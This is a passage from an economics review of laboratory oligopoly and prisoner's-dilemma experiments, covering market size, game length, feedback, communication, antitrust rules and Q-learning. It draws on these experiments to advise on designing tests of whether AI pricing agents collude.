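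The labels on the choices mattered too. In the normalised markets, participants chose a number from 0 to 16 that stood for an output from 8 to 24. Higher numbers meant more output for half of them and less for the other half. Reversing the scale raised the index by 0.24, far more than any change in the number of firms did. Hanaki and Masiliūnas attribute this mostly to the appeal of the number 10, which stood for an output of 18 on the original scale and 14 on the reversed one, one above the Nash output and the other below it.

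Choices in the small normalised markets were also more scattered. The average participant chose an output closer to the cartel level than to the Nash level in 5.8 of the 20 rounds with two firms and in 3.0 with four. Counting only these collusive choices would have shown an effect of the number of firms, but high outputs were more common in the small markets too, so average output hardly differed.

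### Other features of the market

Engel estimates the effect of many other features in the same way, one at a time.

| Feature | Change in collusion, in points | Significant after clustering? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee to match rivals' prices | +48 | Yes |
| Sellers post offers, with no negotiation or auction | +36 | Yes |
| Differentiated products (substitutes) | +19 | Yes |
| Constant unit cost | +17 | Yes |
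| Fixed cost | +11 | No |
| Asymmetric firms | −2 | No |
| Quantity competition instead of price | −8 | No |
| Limited capacity | −17 | Yes |
| Human buyers instead of a program | −22 | Only weakly |

The logit market has posted prices, differentiated products, constant unit costs, unlimited capacity and simulated buyers. In Engel's data, each of these features is associated with more collusion. The effects can't simply be added together, because he estimated most of them separately and the features often occur together. The effect of differentiation is also partly built into his scale, since firms with differentiated products earn a margin even at the Nash equilibrium. But a designer who wants to know whether a result depends on a market that favours collusion could start by limiting capacity.

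The entry on asymmetry needs the most care because Engel's figure pools every kind of difference between firms and relies heavily on comparisons between papers. Horstmann compared price-setting markets that differed only in whether one firm had a better product, which raised that firm's Nash profit to one and a half times its rivals'. With this advantage, the profit index was 29 points lower with three firms and 22 points lower with four. That is good evidence that this kind of asymmetry makes collusion harder, even though the pooled data show no clear effect.

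### Setting prices or setting quantities

Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, compared price and quantity competition using four earlier studies that had tested both. The Friedman index was usually lower in the price markets, so theory would predict less collusion there, but they found more collusion in the price markets in every comparison but one. In Fouraker and Siegel's duopolies with full information, for example, price-setters scored 0.52 and quantity-setters −0.24 on the index that is zero at the Nash equilibrium.

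The title slightly overstates how much price-setters collude. In one of the other studies, four firms with full information scored 0.04 when they set prices and −0.23 when they set quantities. The price-setters were at Nash, and the gap arose because the quantity-setters overproduced. Horstmann's results also depend on the benchmark. Price-setters scored about 23 points higher than quantity-setters when the scale started at the Nash price, but the two groups scored the same when it started at the perfectly competitive price. Nash prices are lower under price competition, so the same price counts as more collusive on the Nash scale.

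Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, removed these differences. Pairs of people played repeated games with neutral labels, and the Nash choice, its payoff and the payoffs from cooperating and cheating were the same in every version. The versions differed in how a self-interested player should respond to a cooperative move. When one firm raises its price, its rival's best response is usually to raise its own price somewhat, which makes prices strategic complements. Quantities are strategic substitutes, because a firm does best to produce more when its rival cuts output.

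There was significantly more cooperation with complements. Some pairs reached full cooperation faster, but most of the difference came from pairs that never reached it. The payoffs show how this can happen. If one player moves ten steps from Nash towards the cooperative choice, a purely self-interested partner follows by about three steps with complements but moves about three steps the other way with substitutes. The pair's average therefore shifts by about 6.5 steps with complements and 3.5 with substitutes, although only one player is trying to cooperate.

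This matters for AI tests because the logit market is a price market. If one agent always charges the monopoly price of 1.93 and the other maximises its profit one period at a time, the second agent's best price is 1.66, well above the Nash price of 1.47. The pair's price index is then about 0.70 and its profit index about 0.72. Neither agent rewards or punishes the other, and the one charging the monopoly price earns slightly less than it would at Nash. Something similar may explain why Keppo and colleagues' pairs of one patient and one short-sighted agent averaged 1.62. If the patient agent charged about 1.68, the short-sighted agent would charge about 1.56, which gives that average. Studies should therefore report each agent's price as well as the mean.

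### Choosing the number of firms

Among people, at least, collusion is easiest to find in duopolies, so they are a sensible place to start. If agents fail to collude with one rival, they are unlikely to collude with three. But collusion with one rival is much weaker evidence that agents would collude in larger markets, so a duopoly score is a poor guide to a market with four firms. Market size also matters when comparing studies. Fish and colleagues' main experiment had two firms and Lee's had four, so a gap between their scores could come from the market as well as from the models.

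A study that varies the number of agents should either hold the incentive to cheat fixed or report the threshold at each size. In the logit market, a designer can hold it fixed with a version of Hanaki and Masiliūnas's method. With two agents, the designer counts the rival's term in the demand formula three times, so each agent has the demand it would have with three identical rivals. The Nash price of 1.33, the best common price of 2.05 and the threshold of 0.56 match those of the four-firm market.

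But the method also lets the two agents take turns, with one charging about 1.80 while the other prices itself out of the market, so that each earns 0.28 on average instead of 0.20. Hanaki and Masiliūnas had a milder form of this problem and restricted the permitted outputs partly to make taking turns less attractive. Unless a designer can rule out turn-taking, it is safer to keep the ordinary market and report the thresholds.

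## Human experiments on how long the game lasts and how it ends

Most of the experiments on market size were short. Huck, Normann and Oechssler's markets ran for 25 periods and Hanaki and Masiliūnas's for 20, so groups of four may have failed to collude because they ran out of time. Experiments with longer markets suggest that extra time helps two firms collude much more than it helps four.

### Markets with 1,200 periods

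Daniel Friedman, Huck, Oprea and Weidenholzer had people play 1,200 periods of four seconds each, and rematched the firms after 400 periods. Participants chose quantities without knowing the profit function, but they saw what every firm had produced and earned in the previous period, so they could easily copy the most successful firm. Copying pushes output up because all firms sell at the same price, so the largest producer earns the most whenever the price is above cost. Output was very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods, but over the full run, markets with two and three firms became more and more collusive.

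Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets. They used a linear demand curve, kept the same people together throughout, and showed the number of remaining periods on the screen. The table converts their average outputs to the scale where 0 is Nash output and 1 is monopoly output.

| Periods | Two firms | Four firms |
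|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | −0.51 | −1.25 |
| 1–400 | −0.21 | −0.78 |
| 401–800 | 0.42 | −0.40 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.45 | −0.33 |
| 1,151–1,200 | 0.26 | −0.25 |
| Whole run | 0.22 | −0.50 |

A test that stopped after 25 or 50 periods would have found fierce competition within pairs that later restricted output, on average, almost halfway to the monopoly level. Few pairs were close to that later average of 0.45, because three sustained the monopoly output and the other three settled near Nash.

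With four firms, output fell for about 600 periods and then levelled off, still above the Nash level. One of the six markets came close to the monopoly output around period 800 but later returned to the Nash level. These results show that a much longer game does not reliably lead four people to collude, though six markets are too few to show that four people never do.

Larger groups may also find it harder to cooperate even when the incentives stay the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) tested this in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* with the prisoner's dilemma, which is like a market with only two possible prices. Each player earns more by defecting (charging the low price) whatever the others do, but all earn more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The researchers varied the number of players while holding fixed the minimum discount factor that cooperation requires,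 and cooperation still fell as groups grew. Hanaki and Masiliūnas found no such direct effect, but their markets had so little collusion that it could hardly have fallen further.

### Telling people when the game will end

In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) had 40 pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma, with ten pairs under each of four termination rules. Each player earned 800 if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 1,000 and the other player 50. With these payoffs, cooperation in an endless game requires a discount factor of at least 0.31.

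| What the players knew | Cooperation in the first 22 periods |
|---|---|
| The game ends after period 22 | 41.8% |
| It lasts at least 22 periods | 51.1% |
| At least 22 periods, then a 1/6 chance of each further one | 60.0% |
| At least 22 periods, then a 5/6 chance of each further one | 61.3% |

The two groups behaved almost identically, even though in theory a one-in-six chance of continuing is too low to support cooperation and a five-in-six chance is high enough. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. In a later version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, Normann and Wallace (2011) also concluded that the ending rule does not significantly affect average cooperation.

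The experiment was too small to rule out a large effect. In the group with a known end, three pairs cooperated almost all the time and three almost never, and cooperation varied nearly as much in the other groups. The gap between the first and last rows of the table is about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 35 points.

Cooperation fell significantly in periods 20 to 22 when players knew the game would stop at 22, with no comparable fall under the other ending rules. Excluding those three periods raises the known-end average only to 44.2 per cent, so the late drop explains little of the gap.

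Hiding the last period from players prevents the final fall in cooperation but can change behaviour earlier in the game. Güth and Hertwig found that pairs who did not know how long their game would last avoided this fall, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle. The experimenter also has to guess when the players expect the game to end.

### Playing again with new partners

The students in Normann and Wallace's experiment played only one game. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, argue that this makes the result uninformative, because players had no chance to learn what the ending rule implied. Their survey pools data on 2,415 people from 15 papers, mostly from games with a random ending. Participants played at least seven games, changing partners between games. The table shows the first-period cooperation that the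 survey's estimates predict for one set of payoffs.

| Game | 10.5% chance of continuing | 89.5% chance of continuing | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49% | 62% | 13 |
| 7th | 30% | 69% | 39 |
| 15th | 20% | 81% | 61 |

A longer expected game has a modest effect on beginners and a very large one on experienced players. Some experiments stopped after the seventh game, which changes the mix from then on, but the two rates were already diverging.

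Experienced players also respond to whether the ending is random or known. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed, known length. Cooperation was higher with the random ending, even when the expected length was the same. One objection to random endings is that participants know no laboratory session can go on forever, so cooperation should unravel anyway. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that last-period cooperation always falls close to zero when the end is known, and that there is no similar drop when it is random.

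Even experienced players often fail to cooperate when theory says they could. In the seventh game, first-period cooperation averaged 49 per cent where an equilibrium could support it and 14 per cent where none could, but in some of the favourable games it was close to zero. Dal Bó and Fréchette explain much of this variation by how confident players must be in their partners. Suppose that a player chooses between a grim trigger and always defecting, and believes that the partner will do one or the other. The grim trigger pays at least as well if the player gives the partner at least this probability of using it too:

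$$p^* = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\ell}{1-(1-\delta)(1+g-\ell)}.$$

Here $g$ is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and $\ell$ is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, both measured as multiples of the gain from mutual cooperation. Cooperation was common only in games where $p^*$ was well below one half.

The same calculation works for the two-firm logit market if each firm chooses between a grim trigger at the monopoly price and always charging the Nash price. Here $g$ is about 0.27 and $\ell$ about 0.92. At a discount factor of 0.95, $p^*$ is only 5 per cent, because a failed attempt to collude lowers a firm's profit for one period, while a successful one raises it for many. At a discount factor of 0.54, $p^*$ rises to 50 per cent. By the standard of the human experiments, the usual AI test market is therefore very favourable to collusion, provided that the agents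 actually apply a discount factor of 0.95.

Chance differences in earlier games also affect whether people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that people are about six percentage points more likely to start by cooperating after a 15-period game than after a five-period one, and 12 points more likely if their previous partner started by cooperating. A designer who uses random endings should therefore draw the game lengths in advance and use the same lengths in every condition.

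### How cooperation unravels when the end is known

By backward induction, nobody should cooperate at any point in a game with a known last period. Earlier experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether people learn this. As players gained experience, they defected earlier in some experiments and later in others. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one to find out why the results differed.

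Their participants played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner and a known length of four or eight periods. In the "easy" version, participants gained less by defecting against a cooperator, and lost less by cooperating with a defector, than in the "difficult" one. The second column of the table gives the required confidence in the partner, calculated with a version of the formula for games of known length. The other columns show cooperation in the first 15 games and in the later ones.

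| Game | Confidence needed | First period | Last period | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 periods | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% | 15% → 9% |
| Difficult, 8 periods | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% | 35% → 33% |
| Easy, 4 periods | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% | 28% → 21% |
| Easy, 8 periods | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% | 60% → 55% |

Longer games seem to produce more cooperation mainly because they leave more time to benefit from it. Many researchers had assumed the reason was that people struggle to reason back through many periods, but the two middle rows are evidence against this. One game is twice as long as the other, yet cooperating requires the same confidence in the partner in both, and first-period cooperation did not differ significantly between them.

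The easy eight-period game shows how the earlier experiments could have reached different results. Beginners switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most planned to cooperate until a chosen period, as long as their partner did too, and then defect for good. This raised cooperation early in the game. But a player who expects their partner to defect from period 5 does best to defect from period 4, so over time players planned to defect earlier. Among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first period, the most common period for it to end came about one period earlier for every ten games played.

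Average cooperation in this version therefore rose from 48 per cent in the first game to 61 per cent in the eighth, then fell to 52 per cent by the thirtieth. The measured effect of experience depends on which games are included, and an experiment that stopped after eight would have shown just the increase. The unravelling was also very slow. When Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games, first-period cooperation stayed above 80 per cent for a long time in the easy eight-period game but quickly fell below 10 per cent in the other three.

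### Separate periods and continuous time

Dividing a game into periods protects anyone who defects, because nobody can respond until the next period. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, nearly removed this protection by letting players change their action every 0.16 seconds. Participants played 23 games, each with a different partner.

Several patterns seen in games with separate periods reversed when play was continuous. When games lasted 20 seconds on average, cooperation was 63 per cent with a known end and 52 per cent with a random one. In 60-second games, the rates were similar, at 66 and 67 per cent. Experience also made cooperation last longer. In 60-second games with a known end, cooperating pairs stopped cooperating for good about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only seven seconds before it in the last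 five.

Bigoni and colleagues think that short games of random length slow down learning. Many end within seconds, before cooperation has paid off, so players get a misleading impression of what works. In another treatment, they used the same mix of lengths but told players each game's length in advance. The comparison suggested that not knowing the length slowed learning more than the variation in length did.

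Quick reactions seem to help players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in an oligopoly experiment, Horstmann found more tacit collusion with separate periods than in continuous time. One possible reason is that players in a prisoner's dilemma have only one way to cooperate, whereas firms must find a common price. Separate periods may make it easier to read a rival's price as a signal. If the result carries over to AI agents, tests with separate periods could overstate collusion in markets where sellers can change prices at any moment.

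The conflict is also a reason to be careful about applying prisoner's dilemma results to markets. In his survey of oligopoly experiments, Engel excluded experiments that used such games without a market description. In an experiment he ran with Rand, people were significantly less likely to cooperate when told they were competing in a market. The prisoner's dilemma results are therefore more useful for suggesting which features of a test matter than for predicting how much collusion will occur in it.

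### Setting the length, the ending and the scoring window

A random ending fixes the discount factor but makes long markets rare. If each period has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, the average market lasts 20 periods. About 29 per cent of markets reach period 25, and about one in 4.6 million reaches period 300. In the Heidelberg duopolies, typical output stayed below the Nash level only after around 400 periods. Agents may learn faster or slower than people, but a test with markets that last 20 periods on average can't show what they would do much later.

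Dal Bó and Fréchette describe two ways around this. The experimenter can guarantee a fixed number of periods, reduce the payoffs by 5 per cent each period, and only then let the game end at random. Or participants can play in blocks of, say, 50 periods without knowing whether the game has already ended. Only the periods before the random end count towards their pay, but the experimenter observes all 50. The choice of method can change how people play, since Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that people defected more when the same discount rate came with a longer expected interaction. A study should therefore use the same method for all the conditions it compares.

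Announcing the last period is simpler, but it encourages price cuts near the end, and the number of periods affected varies. The last three of 22 periods were affected among Normann and Wallace's beginners, while Embrey and colleagues' experienced players often stopped cooperating after four or five of eight periods. Dropping a standard number of final periods may therefore remove too few or too many. A plot of the average price in every period shows where the fall begins.

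The choice of scoring window depends on what the researcher wants to know. Fouraker and Siegel reported only the next-to-last round, whereas later experimenters have usually averaged over the whole treatment. A late window shows where a market settled, as long as no end-game price cut falls inside it. An average over the whole run includes the time the firms took to start colluding, so it is closer to what customers paid. In the Heidelberg duopolies, the score was 0.26 over the last 50 periods and 0.45 over the last 400. The pairs knew the end was coming, so the lower late score may be an end-game effect, but so few pairs colluded that it could also reflect a single pair ceasing to collude.

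Playing several markets teaches things that playing one long market does not. A person who plays 300 periods against one rival learns about that rival, while a person who plays 15 shorter games also learns how games end and how strangers tend to behave. If agents start every session with a blank history, 20 sessions are 20 first games, and the ending rule affected people least in their first games. To test the effect of experience separately from that of length, a designer could let agents carry their notes into a new market with a different rival, and vary the number of markets independently of their length.

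## Human experiments on information and communication

People in the 1,200-period quantity markets may have competed so hard at first because they could copy the highest earner. Other experimenters have varied what participants know. They can reveal or hide the demand function, rivals' past choices and rivals' past profits, and can describe the task as a market or in neutral words. The best-documented effect is that people compete harder when they see rivals' profits.

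### Seeing what rivals earn

Fiala and Suetens pooled 50 treatments from 18 oligopoly studies with 1,339 participants, all in markets of at least three firms without communication. On a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and higher values mean more collusion, the 36 treatments that hid individual rivals' profits averaged 0.00, and the 14 that showed them averaged −0.53.

This result fits a model by the economist Vega-Redondo, in which firms copy whichever firm earned the most in the previous period and occasionally try something else. When firms sell identical goods and choose how much to produce, such copying eventually drives the price down to cost.

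Copying would also lower prices in the logit market. If all firms have the same cost and quality, the denominators in the demand formula cancel, and the ratio of two firms' profits in any period is

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \frac{(p_i-c)\,e^{-p_i/\mu}}{(p_j-c)\,e^{-p_j/\mu}}.$$

The expression $(p-c)\,e^{-p/\mu}$ is largest at $p = c+\mu$, which is 1.25 with the usual values. A firm that charges 1.25 therefore earns at least as much as each of its rivals, whatever they charge. If every price is above 1.25, the firm with the lowest price earns the most, so firms that copy the top earner lower their prices past the Nash price towards 1.25. That price gives a price index of −0.49 with two firms and −0.11 with four. Fish and colleagues' history table leaves out rivals' profits, and adding them would be a simple test of whether language models imitate too.

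Fiala and Suetens also used regressions to separate the effects of different kinds of feedback. The table shows how much each kind changed the collusion score. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant.

| Also in the regression | Each rival's profit | Each rival's choice | Group's combined choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.48 | −0.19* | +0.31 |
| All other kinds of feedback | −0.78 | +0.56 | +0.34 |
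| The same, plus the form of competition | −0.64 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| The same, plus the Friedman index | −0.40 | +0.16* | +0.36 |

The estimates vary because experimenters who show each rival's profit usually show each rival's choice too, which makes the two effects hard to separate in a regression. Their combined effect varies much less. In each of the last three rows, showing every rival's choice and profit instead of only the group's combined choice lowers the score by 0.55 to 0.60.

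Most of these comparisons are between different laboratories, and about three quarters of the treatments were quantity markets. Fiala and Suetens worried that journals might favour studies that find an effect of feedback, so they repeated the analysis without the studies designed to look for one. With only 24 to 28 treatments left, the estimated effect of showing profits remained large, at −0.58 or −0.86 depending on the controls. The estimated effect of showing the group's combined choice changed from positive to negative.

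Imitation may not be the whole explanation. Seeing rivals' profits could also make people think more about money or resent unequal earnings. People can imitate only after they have seen some profits, so Fiala and Suetens checked the first period and found no significant effect. The result is very weak evidence for oligopolies, because the first-period estimate was −0.48, about as large as the effect over the whole game, but far too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The evidence is better for public goods games, in which people choose how much to pay into a shared fund, because the first-period estimate there was almost exactly zero.

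### Imitation in quantity and price markets

A comparison within one laboratory avoids many of these problems. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, put 96 people into four-firm markets with differentiated products for 40 periods. Everyone knew the demand and cost functions and had a calculator that found the most profitable response to any average of the rivals' choices. After each period, half of the groups learned only their rivals' average choice, while the other half also saw each rival's choice and profit. The table shows the results for the last 20 periods, converted to the scale that starts at Nash, and the score that Vega-Redondo's kind of imitation would eventually produce.

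| Firms set | Average choice only | Each rival's choice and profit too | Prediction from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.60 |
| Prices | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

The extra information made quantity markets significantly more competitive, but the small difference in price markets was not significant. Huck and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to copy a lower price because it obviously reduces what they earn per unit, whereas the loss from copying a larger output is harder to see. A simpler possible explanation is that even complete imitation would have lowered the score in these price markets by only about 0.12 (last column), which an experiment with six groups per condition could easily miss.

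In the quantity markets, people seemed to imitate the top earner. When they could see rivals' profits, half of their choices were within 10 per cent of the previous top earner's output, while only a third were within 10 per cent of the most profitable reply. In the price markets, imitation and the most profitable reply fitted people's choices about equally well.

A two-firm logit market would be a better place to look for imitation in pricing, because the imitation price is far below the Nash price. But seeing each other's profits evidently doesn't stop two people from colluding, since Fouraker and Siegel's price-setting pairs could see them and still averaged 0.52 on the Nash scale.

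Seeing only rivals' choices may have the opposite effect. The economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to collusion, so publishing each firm's prices should help a cartel. Huck and colleagues cite a Danish case that fits this argument. In October 1993, the competition authority published the transaction prices of individual concrete producers to make the market more transparent, and prices then rose by 15 to 20 per cent. They also cite a three-firm laboratory experiment by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans, in which competition was slightly weaker when people saw only rivals' quantities than when they also saw profits.

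Less evidence exists on how knowledge of the demand function affects prices. In a 1968 experiment by Dolbear and colleagues, some sellers did not know how a competitor's price would affect their own profit, and their average prices did not differ significantly from those of fully informed sellers. A language model usually has to discover more than these less informed sellers did, since its prompt often doesn't describe how even its own price affects sales.

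How information is presented may affect competition even when its content stays the same. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend gave everyone the same facts but varied the emphasis and the time allowed for decisions. Competition tended to be stronger when the presentation emphasised rivals' actions and profits over the structure of the market. The layout of an agent's history table could therefore affect the prices it sets.

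### Calling the game a market

In *What does "clean" really mean?*, Engel and Rand (2014) tested whether the description of a task changes behaviour when the payoffs stay the same. They recruited 809 Americans online to play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 8 cents if both defected, while a lone defector earned 28 cents and the other player earned nothing. With neutral wording, 74 per cent cooperated. When the instructions said that the players were competing by setting prices in a market, 57 per cent cooperated. In a second version, where defecting paid more, the same change of wording reduced cooperation from 54 to 39 per cent.

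Describing the game as a team effort produced about as much cooperation as neutral wording did. Engel and Rand conclude that people given no context for the game assume a cooperative one, so neutral wording doesn't remove the effect of framing.

The experiment had only one round, so nobody could punish a defector later. It shows that wording affects people's initial willingness to cooperate, but not whether wording affects how well they sustain high prices. It also can't separate the effect of the word "competing" from that of the market setting. A test with AI agents could separate the two by comparing a neutral prompt, a market prompt, and a market prompt that calls the other firms competitors, all with the same payoffs.

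### Letting the firms talk

In these experiments, letting firms talk affects collusion more than any of the differences in information do. In theory, talking should change little, because promises are not binding and a firm gains as much from breaking one as from cheating on an unspoken understanding.

Fonseca and Normann had groups of two, four, six or eight firms sell identical goods at whole-number prices from 0 to 100. The cheapest firm served all the customers, and firms that tied for the lowest price shared them. Each group played 29 periods without communicating, then 24 periods in which everyone could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

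Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison in quantity markets, with different people in the silent and talking groups. The table shows both sets of results on the scale that starts at Nash. For the price markets, the score also equals the share of monopoly profit that the firms earned.

| Firms | Prices: silent | Prices: talking | Gain | Quantities: silent | Quantities: talking | Gain |
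|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.54 | | | |

In the price markets, talking helped groups of four the most. Pairs already did fairly well without talking, while groups of six and eight found it hard to collude even when they could talk. But the evidence for this pattern is weak. There were only six groups of each size, and the difference in gains between groups of two and groups of four was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.055). Over the last five periods of talking, groups of four and six gained about equally.

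In the quantity markets, talking brought groups of every size close to the monopoly output, so the gain was as large with six firms as with four and didn't peak as it did in the price markets. Measured in money, the gain kept rising with the number of firms, because larger groups earn less at the Nash equilibrium and so have more to gain. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that agreements survived better in the quantity markets because cheating did less damage. A firm still earns something when a rival overproduces, but it earns nothing when a rival undercuts it in the price market.

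When groups in the price markets could exchange messages, someone usually proposed a price of 100 straight away, and 14 of the 24 groups charged it in the first period in which they could talk. In groups that couldn't talk, the firms never all charged 100 at once after the early periods, even in groups of two. In five of the groups that could talk, the firms took turns being the cheapest, with one charging 99 while the rest charged 100, and nobody cheated on these arrangements.

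People seldom threatened one another. When a firm cheated, the others complained, the cheat often apologised, and the group tried again. In one pair, the cheat offered the other firm the next round's customers. In eight of the 19 cases in which a firm broke a common price of 100 by charging 99, the group prevented any further fall. Groups punished cheating late or not at all. One group of eight held the price at 100 for 12 periods and then tolerated three periods of cheating. After a fourth, two firms charged zero, but the group never managed to collude again.

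Talking helped firms collude even where collusion should be impossible under the standard theory. Eight firms with identical products need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to sustain collusion with a grim trigger, but the chance of another period was only 0.83 once the random ending began. The eight-firm groups still charged, on average, more than half of the monopoly price.

The effect also lasted after the talking stopped. Fonseca and Normann had six more groups of four talk first and then play in silence. Their average price was 89 while they could talk and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 for groups that started in silence. Groups that played both parts in silence averaged 3 and then 6, so experience alone doesn't explain the difference.

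Communication may also change how information affects collusion. Fiala and Suetens cite a quantity experiment by Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans in which firms could communicate. Showing individual profits increased collusion in that experiment, the opposite of the pattern in markets without communication. Perhaps firms that have made an agreement use the figures to check for cheating rather than to copy the top earner.

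### Price announcements

Firms can also communicate without a conversation. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) compared silent markets, markets with free chat, and markets where each firm could announce a price before setting its real one. The announcement was a single number and did not bind the firm. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the price that maximised joint profit was 102.

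Without communication, pairs with identical costs averaged 69.5 in periods 21 to 40, and groups of three averaged 56.3. Announcements raised the average for pairs by about ten, but the pairs varied so much that the increase was at best marginally significant. Of the 12 pairs, five settled on a high common price and five stayed near the competitive level. With announcements, groups of three averaged 57.7, almost the same as without communication, and groups of four did no better.

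Harrington and colleagues attribute the failure to what each firm has to believe about the others. With two firms, the one that announces a high price only has to convince its rival. With three, the second firm must also believe that the third was convinced, and a single announced price gives it little reason to believe that.

Price announcements also did less to help pairs coordinate when one firm had lower costs. Prices rose, but the firms did not settle on a stable pattern. Firms with different costs may want to divide the market unequally, which they can't propose by announcing a price. Free chat led to high prices in every kind of market tested, including pairs with different costs and groups of four.

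### Fines, leniency and rewards

Most laboratory oligopolies have no penalty for collusion, as Engel notes. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, added one. Pairs of firms with differentiated products chose prices from 0 to 12, where the Nash price was 3 and the monopoly price 9. Before each choice, they could open a structured discussion of prices if both agreed to. Doing so counted as forming a cartel, and the experimenters compared four legal regimes:

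- In the laissez-faire regime, cartels were legal.
- In the fines regime, the authority might detect and fine a cartel, and either member could report it but would still have to pay.
- Under leniency, the first firm to report got a reduced fine.
- Under the reward regime, a firm that reported received money financed by the other firm's fine.

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised the average price above the laissez-faire level, and the surviving cartels charged more than cartels did when they were legal. If fines had done nothing but deter the less successful cartels, the average price would have risen among the surviving cartels but not across all markets. Bigoni and colleagues found that people reported cartels to punish members who cheated, even though they had to pay a fine themselves. The threat of a report helped cartels sustain higher prices.

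Leniency reduced the number of cartels further than fines alone and led to lower prices, but not lower than under laissez-faire. The cartels that still formed were more stable, apparently because people expected very low prices after a firm cheated and reported. Rewards for reporting brought prices down to the competitive level, though some people still formed cartels, mainly to report their partner and collect the money.

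These results depend on the details of the rules. In an earlier experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent with groups of three, leniency lowered prices and made cartels less stable. In another, by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, rewards did not deter cartels any better than leniency did. Bigoni and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their results and Hinloopen and Soetevent's to timing. In the Bigoni experiment, participants could report a cartel before rivals found out about a price cut, so a firm could cheat and protect itself from the fine at the same time.

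### Specifying what agents see, say and risk

A study should publish the complete prompt and a sample history table, since "full information" can mean several different things. It should also state whether each agent knows the demand function and its rivals' costs, individual prices and profits. Hiding profits may not prevent imitation, because an agent that knows all firms have the same costs and sees everyone's prices and sales can work the profits out. To test the effect of profit information, a designer should leave the other columns of the table unchanged.

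The average price can also mislead when some firms sell nothing. In Fonseca and Normann's silent markets, the average posted price rose from 18 with four firms to 29 with eight, because more firms in the larger groups tried to signal with high prices. But the price customers paid fell from 6 to 1. Weighting each price by the quantity sold avoids this problem.

Markets with and without communication need separate sessions with fresh agents. If agents keep their notes after the experimenter turns off the message channel, they may carry an agreement into the silent periods, as human subjects did. A study of that carry-over should also include a control group that never communicates. Letting people only announce prices had much weaker effects than letting them chat freely, so results from one kind of channel may not apply to another.

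A study can also vary the antitrust rule. It can state in the prompt that price fixing is illegal, to test whether an agent obeys a stated rule, and it can deduct a fine from the agent's profit, to test whether the agent responds to a penalty. It can vary these independently, along with the chance of detection and the option to report. The study should count agreements and also measure prices across all markets, because fines in the human experiment led to fewer agreements but higher prices. The profit index should use profits before fines. Otherwise, a cartel that overcharges its customers and then pays a large fine could get the same score as firms that competed.

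## Simulations with learning algorithms

Economists use pricing programs to test whether collusion can arise from trial and error alone, because a program can start with no knowledge of the market and play millions of periods. People in laboratory markets already have ideas about business and usually play only a few dozen periods. Most studies with pricing programs use Q-learning.

### How Q-learning sets a price

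A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. In the standard version, the situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged last period. With 15 permitted prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit the program will earn if it charges that price in that situation and then always chooses the price with the highest estimate.

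After each period, the program revises a single entry, for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $s$ is the old situation, $p$ the price, $\pi$ the profit, $s'$ the new situation and $\delta$ the discount factor. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the newest experience.

Suppose both firms charged 1.93 last period and the program's entry for undercutting to 1.66 is 6.00. The program tries 1.66, earns 0.412, and moves to a row whose best entry is 5.50. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the entry for undercutting becomes 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 5.50), or about 5.95. If the rival regularly answers low prices with low prices, the entry will keep falling. A program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts without any concept of a rival or a threat.

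The program sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always chose the highest entry it would never test most of the others. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, it picks at random every time at first, about 14 per cent of the time after 500,000 periods, and eventually almost never.

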